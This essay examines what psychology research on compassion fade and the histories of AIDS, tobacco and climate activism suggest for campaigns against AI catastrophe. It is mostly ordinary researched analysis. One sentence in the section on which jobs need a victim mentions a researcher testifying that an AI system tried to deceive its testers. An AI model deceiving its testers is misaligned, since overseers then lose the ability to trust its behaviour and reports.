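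Cameron and Payne proposed instead that people damp their emotions in advance to protect themselves, because they expect that caring about a large group will overwhelm them or cost too much. According to Markowitz and colleagues, Cameron and Payne found greater sympathy for one victim than for eight only among people who were good at controlling their emotions, as one would expect if the damping is deliberate. Västfjäll and colleagues object that damping should reduce distress, yet distress didn't fall in their studies as the number of children rose. The pleasant feeling of helping did fall, and that feeling predicted donations. The objection is reasonable, but it also suggests that "compassion fade" may partly be a loss of pleasure in helping. If so, it is weak evidence about whether people become less afraid as a threat gets bigger.

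The remaining explanation is that people respond to the share of a problem they can solve, so help feels futile when most of the problem will remain. Slovic describes students who supported an airport-safety measure more strongly when it would save 98% of 150 lives than when it would save 150 lives, presumably because 98% sounds nearly perfect and 150 is hard to judge without a comparison. This explains the refugee camp findings well. It only partly explains the Swedish donations, because students in that study thought a gift was slightly less likely to make a difference for two children than for one, but that belief didn't account for the gap in what they gave.

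These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different advice. If attention is the problem, campaigners should describe humanity as a single unit, or one town in detail. If people are protecting themselves, bigger numbers will make them turn away faster, and a manageable request might work better. If people care less when their help seems like a drop in the ocean, a law that prevented extinction may appeal to them because it would save 100% of the people in danger. They may still see little point in writing a letter to support it, since one letter is very unlikely to decide whether the law passes.

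### When people can compare

In most of these experiments, each participant sees a single appeal, so the number of victims is hard to judge because there is nothing to compare it with. Almost everyone agrees that saving more people is better, and they tend to act on this when they see the options together. In one study, people who saw both options were willing to give twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100, while people who saw only one option would give the same for either. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also found that far fewer students favored the disease with fewer victims when the grant applications were listed together with the number of lives each would save.

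Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, looked for compassion fade in real donations on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where visitors browse a grid of appeals. He used software to count the people in the main picture of more than 60,000 projects and compared projects in the same category with similar descriptions. Projects that pictured more people raised about the same or more, depending on the statistical model, which doesn't look like compassion fade. But the data are observational, and a family of six may also have more friends to ask for money than someone on their own. The number of people pictured also isn't necessarily the number the money will help.

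Large disasters also attract more money than small ones. *Perceived human and material costs of disasters as drivers of donations* (Zagefka, 2021) attributes this to the greater suffering donors perceive. Private donors gave more than $1 billion after the 2004 Asian tsunami. Västfjäll and colleagues reply that such disasters are sudden and get weeks of vivid coverage, which a chronic problem like hunger doesn't. An AI catastrophe that hasn't happened doesn't get such coverage either, but campaigners could compare it to dangers people already take seriously, such as pandemics and nuclear war, instead of presenting a huge death toll alone.

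### How bad do people think extinction would be?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to consider peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the larger difference between peace and 99%. He himself thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse, because survivors could rebuild and civilization might last for millions of years. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. They called extinction "uniquely bad" for a participant who judged the step from 80% to 100% to be the larger one. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, the shares who did so were:

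| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants would live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The researchers conclude that people normally focus on the deaths and neglect the lost future. When the harm was less immediate, or when a few sentences drew attention to the future, more people agreed with Parfit. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with him.

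The participants behind the low figure in the first row seem to have been counting the people alive now, which is a respectable moral position. With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion, so someone who felt every death in full would still call the first step four times as bad. The low figure should therefore not be read as psychic numbing.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. Respondents rated the need to prevent it at 6.0 on average on a seven-point scale, and they rated work against it as more important than other areas of government such as health care and education. These answers are easy to give, and it's a little startling that 22% didn't call extinction bad. But a campaigner can persuade people that extinction should be prevented without converting them to Parfit's view, because the deaths of people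 now alive are reason enough for most of them. The experiments don't show whether talk of a long future would make anyone more willing to act.

The possibility that nothing will happen may be a bigger obstacle. Västfjäll and colleagues gave students a choice between two responses to a train leaking poisonous gas. One would lead to either 40 or 60 deaths and the other to either 150 or none, with equal chances in each case. About half chose the second, although its expected toll was 75 deaths instead of 50, and many said they liked the chance of losing nobody. When the better outcome of the gamble included the death of one named engineer, only 34% chose it. This change both identified a victim and removed the chance of zero deaths, so we can't tell from the study which of these put people off. The gamble that developers of advanced AI offer the public still includes a chance that nobody dies.

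### When the listener is one of the victims

In nearly all of this research, comfortable people are asked to help strangers. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the listener and the listener's children, so there are good reasons to doubt that numbing would work the same way. Slovic himself argues that quick emotional reactions evolved to protect individuals, their families and their small communities, and that they fail when the victims are numerous and far away.

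As a death toll rises, the danger to each listener can grow faster than sympathy for the dead. Suppose a disaster kills 80 million people chosen at random from 8 billion. Each listener has a 1% chance of dying. If the disaster kills all 8 billion, the chance is 100%. On the square-root curve, sympathy for the dead grows tenfold, but the danger to the listener, and to each of the listener's children, grows a hundredfold. A parent can want to prevent the second disaster for their children's sake without feeling anything about eight billion people.

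None of the experiments described here tested this, and Slovic's account is only partly reassuring, since he says the same reactions respond to dangers that are present, visible and immediate. An AI catastrophe is none of these yet, and people also find ways to avoid thinking about death. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, whom both Slovic and Fetherstonhaugh quote, said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could speak impersonally about a nuclear war that left "our big cities" in ruins and a hundred million people dead.

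## What the sick and dying did for tobacco control and AIDS activism

In most experiments on charitable giving, the victim is a child in a photograph who takes no part in the appeal. In real campaigns, victims testify, recruit members, sue companies and argue with officials, so a campaign could depend heavily on them even if their photographs add little to a fundraising letter. In the American campaigns over AIDS and smoking, victims did at least six jobs:

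- **Testimony:** they showed that the harm was real and what it was like.
- **Membership:** they and the people close to them founded groups and did the work.
- **Urgency:** they made delay look like a decision to let people die.
- **Expertise from experience:** they knew things about the problem that officials didn't.
- **Legal injury:** they had suffered a loss that a court could hear about.
- **Moral authority:** they made opponents look heartless.

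AIDS and smoking each killed large numbers of Americans for years without causing much public outrage, largely because many people blamed those who died.

### Deaths that caused little outrage

Doctors identified AIDS in 1981. According to Montalvo (2021), in *How AIDS Activists Used ‘Die-Ins’ to Demand Attention to the Growing Epidemic*, for years President Reagan did not acknowledge the epidemic and the news media largely ignored the deaths. By early March 1987, the government still had not approved any drug to treat the disease.

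Many of the people who died of AIDS were gay men or people who injected drugs. Nursing Clio's *Love and Rage* (2017) notes that reporters called hemophiliacs and babies with HIV "innocent victims", which implied that everyone else deserved the disease. In a 1988 debate on AIDS funding, Senator Jesse Helms blamed sodomy for every case in the country. According to Renfro's *I Am the Face of AIDS* (2024), many funeral home workers refused to touch the bodies.

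AIDS research was already getting some federal money in 1984. The Los Angeles Times article *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) cites a breast cancer advocate's complaint that year that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient. But there were still few AIDS patients, so a high figure per patient didn't mean a large budget.

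Smoking killed far more people than AIDS. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that it causes lung cancer, and by the early 1990s it was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. The television actor William Talman filmed an anti-smoking advertisement in 1968 while dying of lung cancer, and a similar message from the film star Yul Brynner aired after his death in 1985. Smokers responded to the evidence, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 25% in the early 1990s. But few people demanded punishment for the tobacco companies, because most regarded smoking as the smoker's own choice.

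Juries often agreed that smokers were responsible for their own illnesses. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who had smoked for about 40 years, sued several cigarette companies and died of lung cancer in 1984. Four years later a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first award of its kind against a cigarette maker, but found her 80% responsible for her illness. Although her injury was clear, an appeals court overturned the award and the family eventually gave up.

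### People with AIDS organize

In June 1983 about a dozen gay men with AIDS met at a health conference in Denver and wrote a short manifesto, which HIV Caucus' *The Denver Principles (1983)* reproduces. They began by rejecting the word "victims", because it "implies defeat", and called themselves "People With AIDS". They urged others with the disease to choose their own representatives, sit on the boards of organizations that served them, and join every AIDS forum "with equal credibility". HIV Caucus, an advocacy group, estimates that the manifesto inspired thousands of organizations. Its demand for a seat on decision-making bodies became central to the movement.

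*Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) explains why people with AIDS built an activist movement when most groups of sick people don't. AIDS struck many people in their twenties and thirties, and after a test became available in 1985, someone who tested positive could expect several years of outwardly normal health in which to be an activist. The gay rights movement had already built organizations, and gay communities included many professionals and people who could raise money. Many women who joined had learned in the feminist health movement of the 1970s to question doctors. The movement therefore included sick people, people who expected to become sick, and friends and allies who were in no unusual danger.

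The best-known AIDS activist group was the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, which started in New York in March 1987. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) describes "getting drugs into bodies" as the group's primary goal. One of its signature tactics was the die-in, in which protesters lay down in public and pretended to be dead. Environmentalists had used die-ins as early as 1970. ACT UP's version forced the police to carry protesters away, and its main audience was the news media. On October 11, 1988, more than 1,000 people protested outside the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. Some lay down holding cardboard tombstones that blamed their deaths on FDA red tape. Within a year, according to Montalvo, the FDA had approved one more drug and expanded access to another, though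 drugs already under review might have become available anyway.

By 1992 some activists thought pretending was no longer enough. The artist David Wojnarowicz had written that friends of people who died of AIDS should drive the bodies to Washington and throw them over the White House fence. ACT UP members marched through New York in his memory that July, and ACT UP Oral History Project's *Political Funerals* counts the march as the group's first political funeral. On October 11, while the AIDS Memorial Quilt was on display nearby, mourners carried the ashes of partners, relatives and friends from the Capitol to the White House and threw them over the fence onto the lawn. Accounts of the crowd at this "Ashes Action" range from several hundred people (WGLT) to about 8,000 (aCurator). David Robinson, who organized the march and brought his partner's ashes, called the quilt useful and important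 but also "very beautiful", and he wanted people to see something that was not beautiful.

Three weeks later, on the day before the presidential election, ACT UP members carried Mark Fisher's body through Manhattan to President Bush's campaign headquarters, behind a banner that said Bush had murdered him. Fisher had asked them to bury him "furiously" because many people still didn't see AIDS as a political crisis.

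The funerals' effect on policy is unclear. Bush lost the election, but nobody has tied that to the funerals, and activists soon became disappointed with Bill Clinton as well. In July 1993 the police stopped them from carrying another member's open coffin to the White House. But the funerals did link a particular person's death to a particular official's decisions. Campaigners against a future disaster can accuse an official of negligence, but they have no deaths to link to it.

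### Patients who learned trial design

AIDS activists could show officials their anger with a die-in, but they needed medical knowledge to explain what was wrong with a drug trial. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how a small number of them acquired it. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film at Harvard, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for ACT UP members. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that a medical student would have deserved punishment for it, but a few years later Richman considered him a sophisticated contributor.

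A healthy person could have written the glossary, but some problems with drug trials were much easier for patients to see. Researchers wanted "clean" data, so many trials excluded people who had taken other drugs. Terry Sutton was going blind from an infection common in people with AIDS, and he couldn't enter a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight because he had already tried a different one. He said his roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. Other patients lied to get into trials, or secretly took additional medicines during them. The rules were making some of the data less reliable, and the patients who broke them knew this before the researchers did.

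The activists were also lucky that experts already disagreed about the issue. In 1983 the Yale physician Alvan Feinstein had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients in tightly controlled conditions, from "pragmatic" ones, which resemble ordinary medical practice. Activists took the pragmatic side, and sympathetic statisticians backed them. The activists made the moral argument that admitting more women, drug users and members of minorities would give people fairer access to experimental drugs, and the scientific argument that it would show whether the drugs worked in everyone who would eventually take them.

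AIDS activists' other advantage was that researchers needed them. A trial can't run if patients refuse to enroll or ignore its rules, and activists persuaded researchers that they could speak for patients and bring out thousands of protesters. Without this leverage, being right about trial design might have achieved much less.

Activists persuaded researchers to broaden the entry criteria for drug trials and let participants take other medicines. They also became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and took part in the FDA's advisory meetings. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible for most AIDS research, said that some of them were more brilliant than some of the scientists. But expertise also separated them from the people they represented. One activist who went on to medical school told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS.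 I represented activists." Some leading activists later favored stricter trials because they wanted firmer evidence about which drugs worked, and others accused them of losing touch.

People with AIDS also had injuries they could take to court. The official definition of AIDS left out many symptoms that women with HIV developed, so the government denied some of these women disability benefits. *Litigating Risk* describes how the lawyer Terry McGovern sued for them in October 1990, while protesters outside the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) chanted that the agency was killing women. In 1993 the CDC added invasive cervical cancer and an immune cell count to its definition. The women could sue because the government had refused them particular benefits, and protesters made the refusal politically embarrassing. It's hard to say whether the lawsuit or the protests mattered more.

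### Ryan White and the price of innocence

Ryan White, a boy from Indiana, did more to move Congress than any other person with AIDS. He had hemophilia, caught HIV from a blood product, and learned that he had AIDS in December 1984, when he was 13. The following summer his school barred him from attending. He fought the decision in court and won, and appeared on national television and at a gala with Elizabeth Taylor. In 1987 Indiana's health commissioner called him perhaps the best-known AIDS victim in the world, and said he posed "the lowest possible political risk" to politicians. He died on April 8, 1990, and about 1,500 people, including the First Lady, attended his funeral.

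The Senate was already considering a bill to pay for AIDS care. It had one sponsor and 25 cosponsors when it was introduced in March, and gained six more in early April. A committee named it after White while he was dying. By the time it passed in May, 66 of the 100 senators had cosponsored it, enough to overcome a filibuster by Helms. Renfro thinks that White's name attracted many of these senators and made the bill almost impossible to oppose. The timing supports this, but popular bills often gain cosponsors as they approach a vote, and years of protest had already made Congress more willing to act. ACT UP and its allies probably helped to create support for the bill, and White made it safe for senators to show that support.

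The CARE Act authorized $882 million for its first year. More than 100,000 Americans had died of AIDS by the time it took effect in August 1990, according to the government timeline *CARE Act Passes Both Houses by Wide Margins*. In October 1990, ACT UP held a die-in around a coffin with the law's name on it. Congress didn't fully fund the program until 1994.

The emphasis on White's innocence also harmed other patients. Renfro (2023), in *The Poster Child for AIDS Obscured as Much About the Crisis*, quotes a schoolmate who said in 1985 that White's illness was sad "because it's not his fault". Helms used White's death to attack gay men, whom he held responsible for it. To get money under the law, states had to be able to prosecute people who knowingly exposed others to HIV, and the law banned spending on needle exchanges. In 1988 the artists' collective Gran Fury had declared in flyers that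 all people with AIDS were innocent, but Renfro judges that this never matched White's symbolic power. White wasn't typical even of American children with AIDS, just over half of whom were Black in 1990.

### How tobacco control found victims nobody could blame

Flight attendants played roughly the same role in tobacco control that Ryan White played in AIDS funding. They hadn't chosen to smoke, but they worked for hours in smoke-filled cabins they couldn't leave. Several testified about this to Congress, which banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights in 1990.

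In 1991 Norma Broin, a flight attendant who had developed lung cancer despite never smoking, sued the cigarette companies on behalf of about 60,000 non-smoking attendants. The companies settled in 1997 by paying $300 million to set up a medical research foundation. The attendants received no money but kept the right to sue individually.

In 1978 a polling firm working for the cigarette makers' lobby group warned that concern about other people's smoke was "the most dangerous development to the viability of the tobacco industry". Smokers could accept a risk for themselves, but they had no obvious right to impose it on a waitress or a child.

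The movement for non-smokers' rights also started before anyone had good evidence that secondhand smoke killed people. Clara Gouin founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution in Maryland in 1971, and Minnesota passed a law restricting smoking in most public places in 1975. The first major studies linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer appeared only in 1981. Many early members hated breathing smoke, so they had a daily irritation as well as a fear of future illness, and an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened yet causes no such irritation.

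Internal documents then weakened the argument that smokers had only themselves to blame. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages from Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher in San Francisco. In one memo from 1963, the company's top lawyer had written, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." Shortly before the leak, the heads of the major cigarette companies had told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. In 1996 a Florida jury that saw some of the documents awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, who had lung cancer after more than 40 years of smoking. After several appeals, Carter became the first individual smoker to collect damages from a cigarette company. Carter and Cipollone were similar plaintiffs, and their cases ended differently largely because jurors now knew more about the companies.

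States, rather than smokers, brought the biggest lawsuits against the tobacco companies. When a smoker sued, the companies could tell the jury that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, but that argument didn't apply to a state. In 1994 Mississippi sued the companies for what it had spent on treating sick smokers who couldn't pay. Other states followed, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing. The states' losses were financial, but they existed only because many people had already become ill.

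### Body bags and former smokers

Part of the settlement money paid for "truth", a national advertising campaign aimed at teenagers that began in 2000. In its best-known advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside the headquarters of Philip Morris in New York, one for each American killed by tobacco every day. The bags were empty, with no names or faces. The pile let people see the size of a number they had heard for years, and its location linked that number to a particular company.

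Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared areas of the United States where teenagers had seen more or less of the "truth" campaign. The share of students who smoked fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and they estimated in 2005 that the campaign caused about 22% of the fall, or around 1.6 percentage points. The study wasn't randomized, so areas that received more advertising may have differed in other ways. The estimate also covers the whole campaign and doesn't isolate the effect of the body bags.

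In 2012 the CDC launched "Tips From Former Smokers", a campaign that showed real, named people with serious illnesses. In one advertisement, Terrie Hall, who had lost her voice box to cancer, got ready for her day by putting in her false teeth, putting on a wig and covering the hole in her throat with a scarf. She died in 2013 at the age of 53. Tim McAfee and colleagues surveyed smokers before and after the first 12 weeks of advertisements. The share who had tried to quit in the previous three months rose from 31.1% to 34.8%, which they estimated to be about 1.6 million additional attempts. They expected at least 100,000 of these smokers to quit for good. Because the campaign was national, the study had no comparison group.

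The CDC got better evidence in 2013 by randomly choosing some media markets to receive extra advertisements. In those markets, 38.9% of smokers tried to quit, compared with 34.9% elsewhere. But the trial only compared more advertisements with fewer, so it couldn't show whether featuring a real victim mattered. A 2009 study of about 1,500 Massachusetts smokers by Sarah Durkin and colleagues came closer to testing that. Smokers with more exposure to highly emotional advertisements or personal stories were more likely to have quit two years later, while other kinds of advertisement showed no clear benefit. However, the researchers grouped emotional advertisements with personal stories, so the result can't be attributed to identified victims alone.

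These results are more encouraging about featuring victims in campaigns than the failed replications of the identifiable-victim effect are. One likely reason is that a smoker watching Terrie Hall sees what could happen to her, whereas someone reading about a hungry child in Mali is deciding whether to help a stranger. Smokers can also protect their own health by quitting, but someone afraid of an AI catastrophe has no comparable personal step to take. The evaluations measured personal behavior, so they provide little evidence about whether such advertisements would lead anyone to protest or call a legislator.

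### Do organized patients bring in money and attention?

AIDS is one unusual case, so the best test is to compare many diseases. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best did this in a 2012 study of 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. She combined federal research budgets with death rates, nonprofits' tax records, and lists of advocates who had testified to Congress (Thomas 2012, *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*). Diseases with strong advocacy organizations received millions of dollars more than others. On average, each additional $1,000 spent on lobbying was associated with $25,000 more in research funding the following year. The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013) quotes a warning that nobody can separate cause from effect here. For example, a promising new treatment could attract both lobbyists and research money.

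Best also found that the way patients were organized changed how Congress thought about research funding. Legislators had once seen it as support for good science that would benefit everybody. As more patients came to hearings, legislators increasingly saw it as help for particular groups of sick people, and then began to ask which groups deserved it. Advocates for other diseases complained that AIDS received too many "dollars per death", and funding gradually came to match each disease's death toll more closely. But lung cancer and liver cancer gained much less than their death tolls predicted, apparently because people associate them with smoking and drinking. Pancreatic cancer is at a disadvantage because most patients die too soon after diagnosis to campaign. Having many identified victims is therefore of limited use if the public blames them or they don't live long enough to organize.

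Some of the gains seem to have come at other patients' expense. The Los Angeles Times describes funding moving away from diseases that mainly affect Black Americans and from those that mainly affect women, except breast cancer. Best's dissertation, *Illnesses as Interests*, found that advocacy for one disease also tended to help others, because it increased the total budget. Both can be true, because the NIH's budget was growing quickly enough that a disease could lose some of its share and still receive more money.

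*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, a later study of rare diseases, suggests that lobbying has a moderate direct effect, which NYU Stern summarizes as 3% to 15% of the NIH's new spending on those diseases. Lobbying worked especially well when it came with a scientific advance or a rise in deaths. AIDS had both. Kaiser (2015), in *What does a disease deserve?*, reports that AIDS had received about 10% of the NIH budget since the early 1990s, even though American death rates from the disease had started to fall sharply two decades before the article.

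Media coverage also depends on who is dying. Armstrong, Carpenter and Hojnacki (2006), in *Whose deaths matter?*, tracked newspaper and broadcast coverage of seven diseases over 19 years. The number of people who suffered from a disease mattered, but diseases that disproportionately affected Black Americans got much less coverage. Diseases got more coverage when more organizations took an interest in them, though this depended on the kind of organization. Armstrong and her colleagues also warned against generalizing from AIDS, since many conclusions scholars had drawn from it didn't hold for the other diseases. Their warning applies to AI campaigners who treat ACT UP as a model. Its members were young and educated, could draw on an existing movement, and had a deadly illness that gave them time to act, a combination few other groups of patients have had.

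### Which jobs need a victim of the same harm

Other people did at least part of most of these jobs, but in several cases they could do them only because someone had already been harmed.

| Job | Does it need a victim of the same harm? | Who else did it |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Yes, to prove that the harm happens | Insiders and leaked documents, on what companies knew |
| Membership | No | Healthy non-smokers and allies of people with AIDS |
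| Urgency | Partly | Protesters with body bags, representing real deaths |
| Expertise from experience | Only for what patients alone could see | Self-taught activists and sympathetic statisticians |
| Legal injury | Somebody must have suffered a loss | States that paid for smokers' care |
| Moral authority | Not clear | Bystanders who had not accepted the risk |

Testimony and legal injury are the hardest for a movement without victims to replace. A researcher can tell a hearing that an AI system tried to deceive its testers, and an employee can reveal that a company ignored a warning, but neither can show that a catastrophe will follow. Courts usually require a plaintiff who has already been harmed or is about to be. Families who say that a chatbot contributed to a child's death meet that requirement, but for a harm other than an AI catastrophe.

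An AI campaign may find it harder to recruit members than AIDS activists did, even though everyone alive would be at risk in an AI catastrophe. Many early AIDS activists weren't yet sick, but a man who tested positive for HIV in 1987 knew that the virus would probably kill him within years. He was much closer to being an identified victim than a statistical one. Nobody can take a test that shows AI will kill them, so a campaign has to recruit people who can reasonably hope that the warnings are wrong.

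AI campaigners may have a stronger claim to moral authority than they realize. Smokers and gay men had to overcome the accusation that they had brought their illness on themselves. Most people who would die in an AI catastrophe had no part in building the technology and never agreed to the risk, which makes them more like flight attendants who breathed passengers' smoke than like smokers. But it is unclear whether being blameless counts for much before anything has happened. The Senate put Ryan White's name on its AIDS bill only when he was dying, though he had been famous for five years.

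Expertise depends less on suffering, but the AIDS activists had bargaining power that outside experts lack, because drug trials couldn't run without patients. AI companies don't need the cooperation of people who might die in a catastrophe, but they do need engineers, customers, investors, and towns to host data centers, and any of these could refuse without having been harmed first.

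## How climate campaigners found victims for a harm that lay in the future

Campaigners on smoking and AIDS could point to sick people from the start, but climate campaigners began with a forecast. When the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun, most of the harm was decades away, and nobody could name a person it had killed. Climate campaigners have since found people who can speak as victims, and researchers have measured some of the results.

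### Why warming didn't alarm people

In 2006 an editor at the Los Angeles Times asked the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert why people weren't panicking about global warming if it was as dangerous as Al Gore said. Gilbert answered in an essay, which he reposted on his blog as *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). He argued that the brain evolved to respond to threats that have four features, and that warming has none of them. Nobody intends it, and it doesn't disgust or insult anyone, since no society has a moral rule about atmospheric chemistry. It threatens people in the future rather than today, and it comes on so slowly that they get used to it. Terrorism has all four features, and Gilbert thought this was why the US government spent billions on preventing it and essentially nothing on preventing warming.

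This was an essay rather than an experiment, and Gilbert says the answers came to him quickly. But his list shows which gaps a campaign might try to fill. Like warming, an AI catastrophe isn't immediate, but it could be sudden, and the usual argument that it could happen involves systems that pursue their own goals. On Gilbert's account, it should be somewhat easier to fear than warming.

Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff wrote a 2012 article about why climate change has so little effect on people's moral judgment. In a summary quoted in UBC's *How do you make an effective moral case for climate action?*, Markowitz says that most people find climate change too complex, distant and abstract to feel much about, and that their moral sense responds mainly to intentional acts that harm "identifiable victims". People who drive to work contribute to climate change without intending harm. Markowitz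 and Shariff also argued that people defend themselves when they feel accused of causing the problem, and that campaigners' usual moral appeals suit liberals better than conservatives.

In *Social Movement Theory and the Prospects for Climate Change Activism* (2017), the Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam asked why climate change had received so much attention but produced so little grassroots activism in the United States. Movements tend to emerge when there is a political opening, when organizations can bring people together, and when someone frames the issue in a way that moves them. McAdam argued that climate change had none of these. Americans became aware of it at a bad time in national politics, the organizations that took it up were poorly suited to mass protest, and the issue was too vague to frame well. The Stanford Daily's *Sociology professor sheds light on reasons for lack of grassroots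 climate change activism* (2017) adds that, in McAdam's view, people have to feel both personally threatened and hopeful about making a difference to join a movement.

In a 2017 Stanford News interview, *Stanford sociologist attempts to explain puzzling lack of grassroots climate change activism*, McAdam said that no part of the American population "owns" climate change the way African Americans own the issue of police violence against them. This may be the most useful idea in his account for AI campaigners. Their problem is worse because an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would threaten all groups about equally, so no group has a special reason to take charge of the issue.

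Surveys from the time fit McAdam's description, showing that concern was common but mobilization was rare. In May 2017 more than half of Americans thought global warming should be a high priority for Congress and the president, but only 12% had contacted a legislator to support action on it in the previous year.

### Children who would live to see it

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, began skipping school to protest outside the Swedish parliament. She started "practically alone", according to Fortune (2019). Thirteen months later, organizers counted more than 7.6 million people at over 6,100 events in 185 countries in one week, according to the campaign group 350.org in *7.6 million people demand action after week of climate strikes* (2019). EBSCO's *September 2019 climate strikes* gives a media figure of more than six million, which nobody could confirm. Even the lower number would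 make the strikes one of the largest protests in history.

The strikers could speak of future climate harm as something likely to affect them. Thunberg will be 47 in 2050, so forecasts for the middle of the century were about her own life. She didn't fit neatly into either of Schelling's categories, because she was a known person who was likely to suffer some harm, but nobody could say what it would be or how bad. In her September 2019 speech to the United Nations, reproduced in The Irish Times' *What Greta Thunberg told the UN*, she accused world leaders of stealing her childhood but called herself "one of the lucky ones", because other people were already suffering and dying.

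Much of the best evidence on what the strikes achieved comes from Germany, where an estimated 300,000 people joined the first global strike on March 15, 2019. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, combined records of nearly 4,000 protests with cell phone data on people's movements to estimate how many people from each county took part. They then measured how the Green Party's vote share had changed since the previous election. The Greens gained an extra 0.76 percentage points where participation was one standard deviation higher. Their average vote share before the strikes was 15.4%.

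Counties already moving toward the Greens may also have produced more protesters, so the researchers used rain on the day of the first global strike to separate the protests' effect from that trend. Rain kept some people at home for reasons unrelated to politics, and counties with a poor turnout that day also had fewer protesters later. This method put the Greens' gain at 0.43 points, with a plausible range from just above zero to 0.85. A more standard version of the same calculation gave a result that wasn't statistically significant. The strikes probably won the Greens some votes, but the evidence that they caused the gain is fairly fragile.

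In a separate survey of about 77,000 people, local protest was associated with more support for the Greens only among parents with children under 18 at home. This suggests that children persuaded their parents, although the survey couldn't show whose children had marched. If so, the most effective spokespeople may have been possible victims whom their listeners already loved. For AI, children would likewise have to believe the warning and raise it with their parents.

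The share of Germans who named environmental protection as one of the country's most pressing issues also rose, from around 10% to almost 60% during 2019. The strikes don't account for all of that increase, but it shows that an issue can become a top public concern while most of the harm is still to come.

Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, used a German survey conducted throughout the year. They compared people who happened to answer shortly before one of 17 prominent protests with people who answered shortly afterwards. In the two weeks after a protest, the share concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher. This increase is small, but 81% of Germans had already been concerned in 2015, so few were left to persuade. An effect was still detectable about a month later. Blockades of coal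 mines and roads raised concern at least as much as peaceful marches did.

People can become more worried about the climate and still dislike the protesters. Clean Energy Wire reports a survey that found German support for the climate movement had halved as people rejected street blockades.

### Islands and villages harmed first

The governments of small island states began warning about rising seas around 1990, and they became good at making the danger visible. In 2009 the cabinet of the Maldives held a meeting underwater in scuba gear, and in 2021 Tuvalu's foreign minister recorded a speech for a UN summit standing knee-deep in the sea. Island governments also campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the 2015 Paris Agreement made this a goal that countries would try to meet.

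In 2019 a group of law students from the Pacific islands proposed asking the International Court of Justice what countries owe each other over climate change. Vanuatu's government took up the idea, and the UN General Assembly sent the question to the court in 2023. In July 2025 the judges issued a non-binding opinion that countries have a legal duty to prevent serious harm to the climate, and that those that breach it may owe compensation.

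Communities in rich countries have spoken as early victims too. Kivalina, an Alaskan village of about 400 people that is losing its land to the sea, sued ExxonMobil and other companies in 2008 for the cost of moving. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, and the village lost its appeal in 2012.

The charity experiments also showed that people respond less to strangers abroad than to their own group, which weakens appeals based on frontline victims. Many of the people warming harms first live far from the voters whose governments could do most about it. They may also go uncounted. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, started from an international database of 226 heat waves between 2000 and 2023. Only nine were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. Those regions get plenty of extreme heat,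 but their heat waves are rarely recorded in the database.

### Working out what warming did to the odds

Scientists used to tell reporters that nobody could blame climate change for any single heat wave or flood. With event attribution, they can estimate how much warming changed the odds of one. Researchers first define the event, for example by the average temperature over a region and number of days. They then use weather records and climate models to estimate how likely such an event is today and how likely it would have been before people warmed the planet. Finally, they divide the first probability by the second.

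Suppose warming has raised a city's yearly chance of a particular kind of heat wave from 1 in 150 to 1 in 50. The probability ratio is (1/50) ÷ (1/150) = 3, so the heat wave is now three times as likely. Over 300 years, the old climate would produce two such heat waves on average, and today's would produce six. Warming therefore accounts for four of the six, or two-thirds of the risk. In general, the share due to warming is 1 − 1/ratio.

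A ratio of three is realistic. Carbon Brief's *Attribution* archive includes a February 2026 report that climate change made the weather behind fires in Chile and Argentina three times as likely. But nobody can calculate which of the six heat waves in the example would have happened without warming. If each killed 30 people, warming would have caused, on average, 120 of the 180 deaths, and nobody could identify the people who died because of it.

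Some newer studies estimate deaths directly, by combining temperatures with research on how heat affects death rates in each city. According to Imperial College London, the first rapid study of this kind covered ten days of heat in 12 European cities in the summer of 2025. It estimated that the heat killed 2,300 people, nearly three times as many as it would have without climate change, which accounted for about 1,500 of the deaths.

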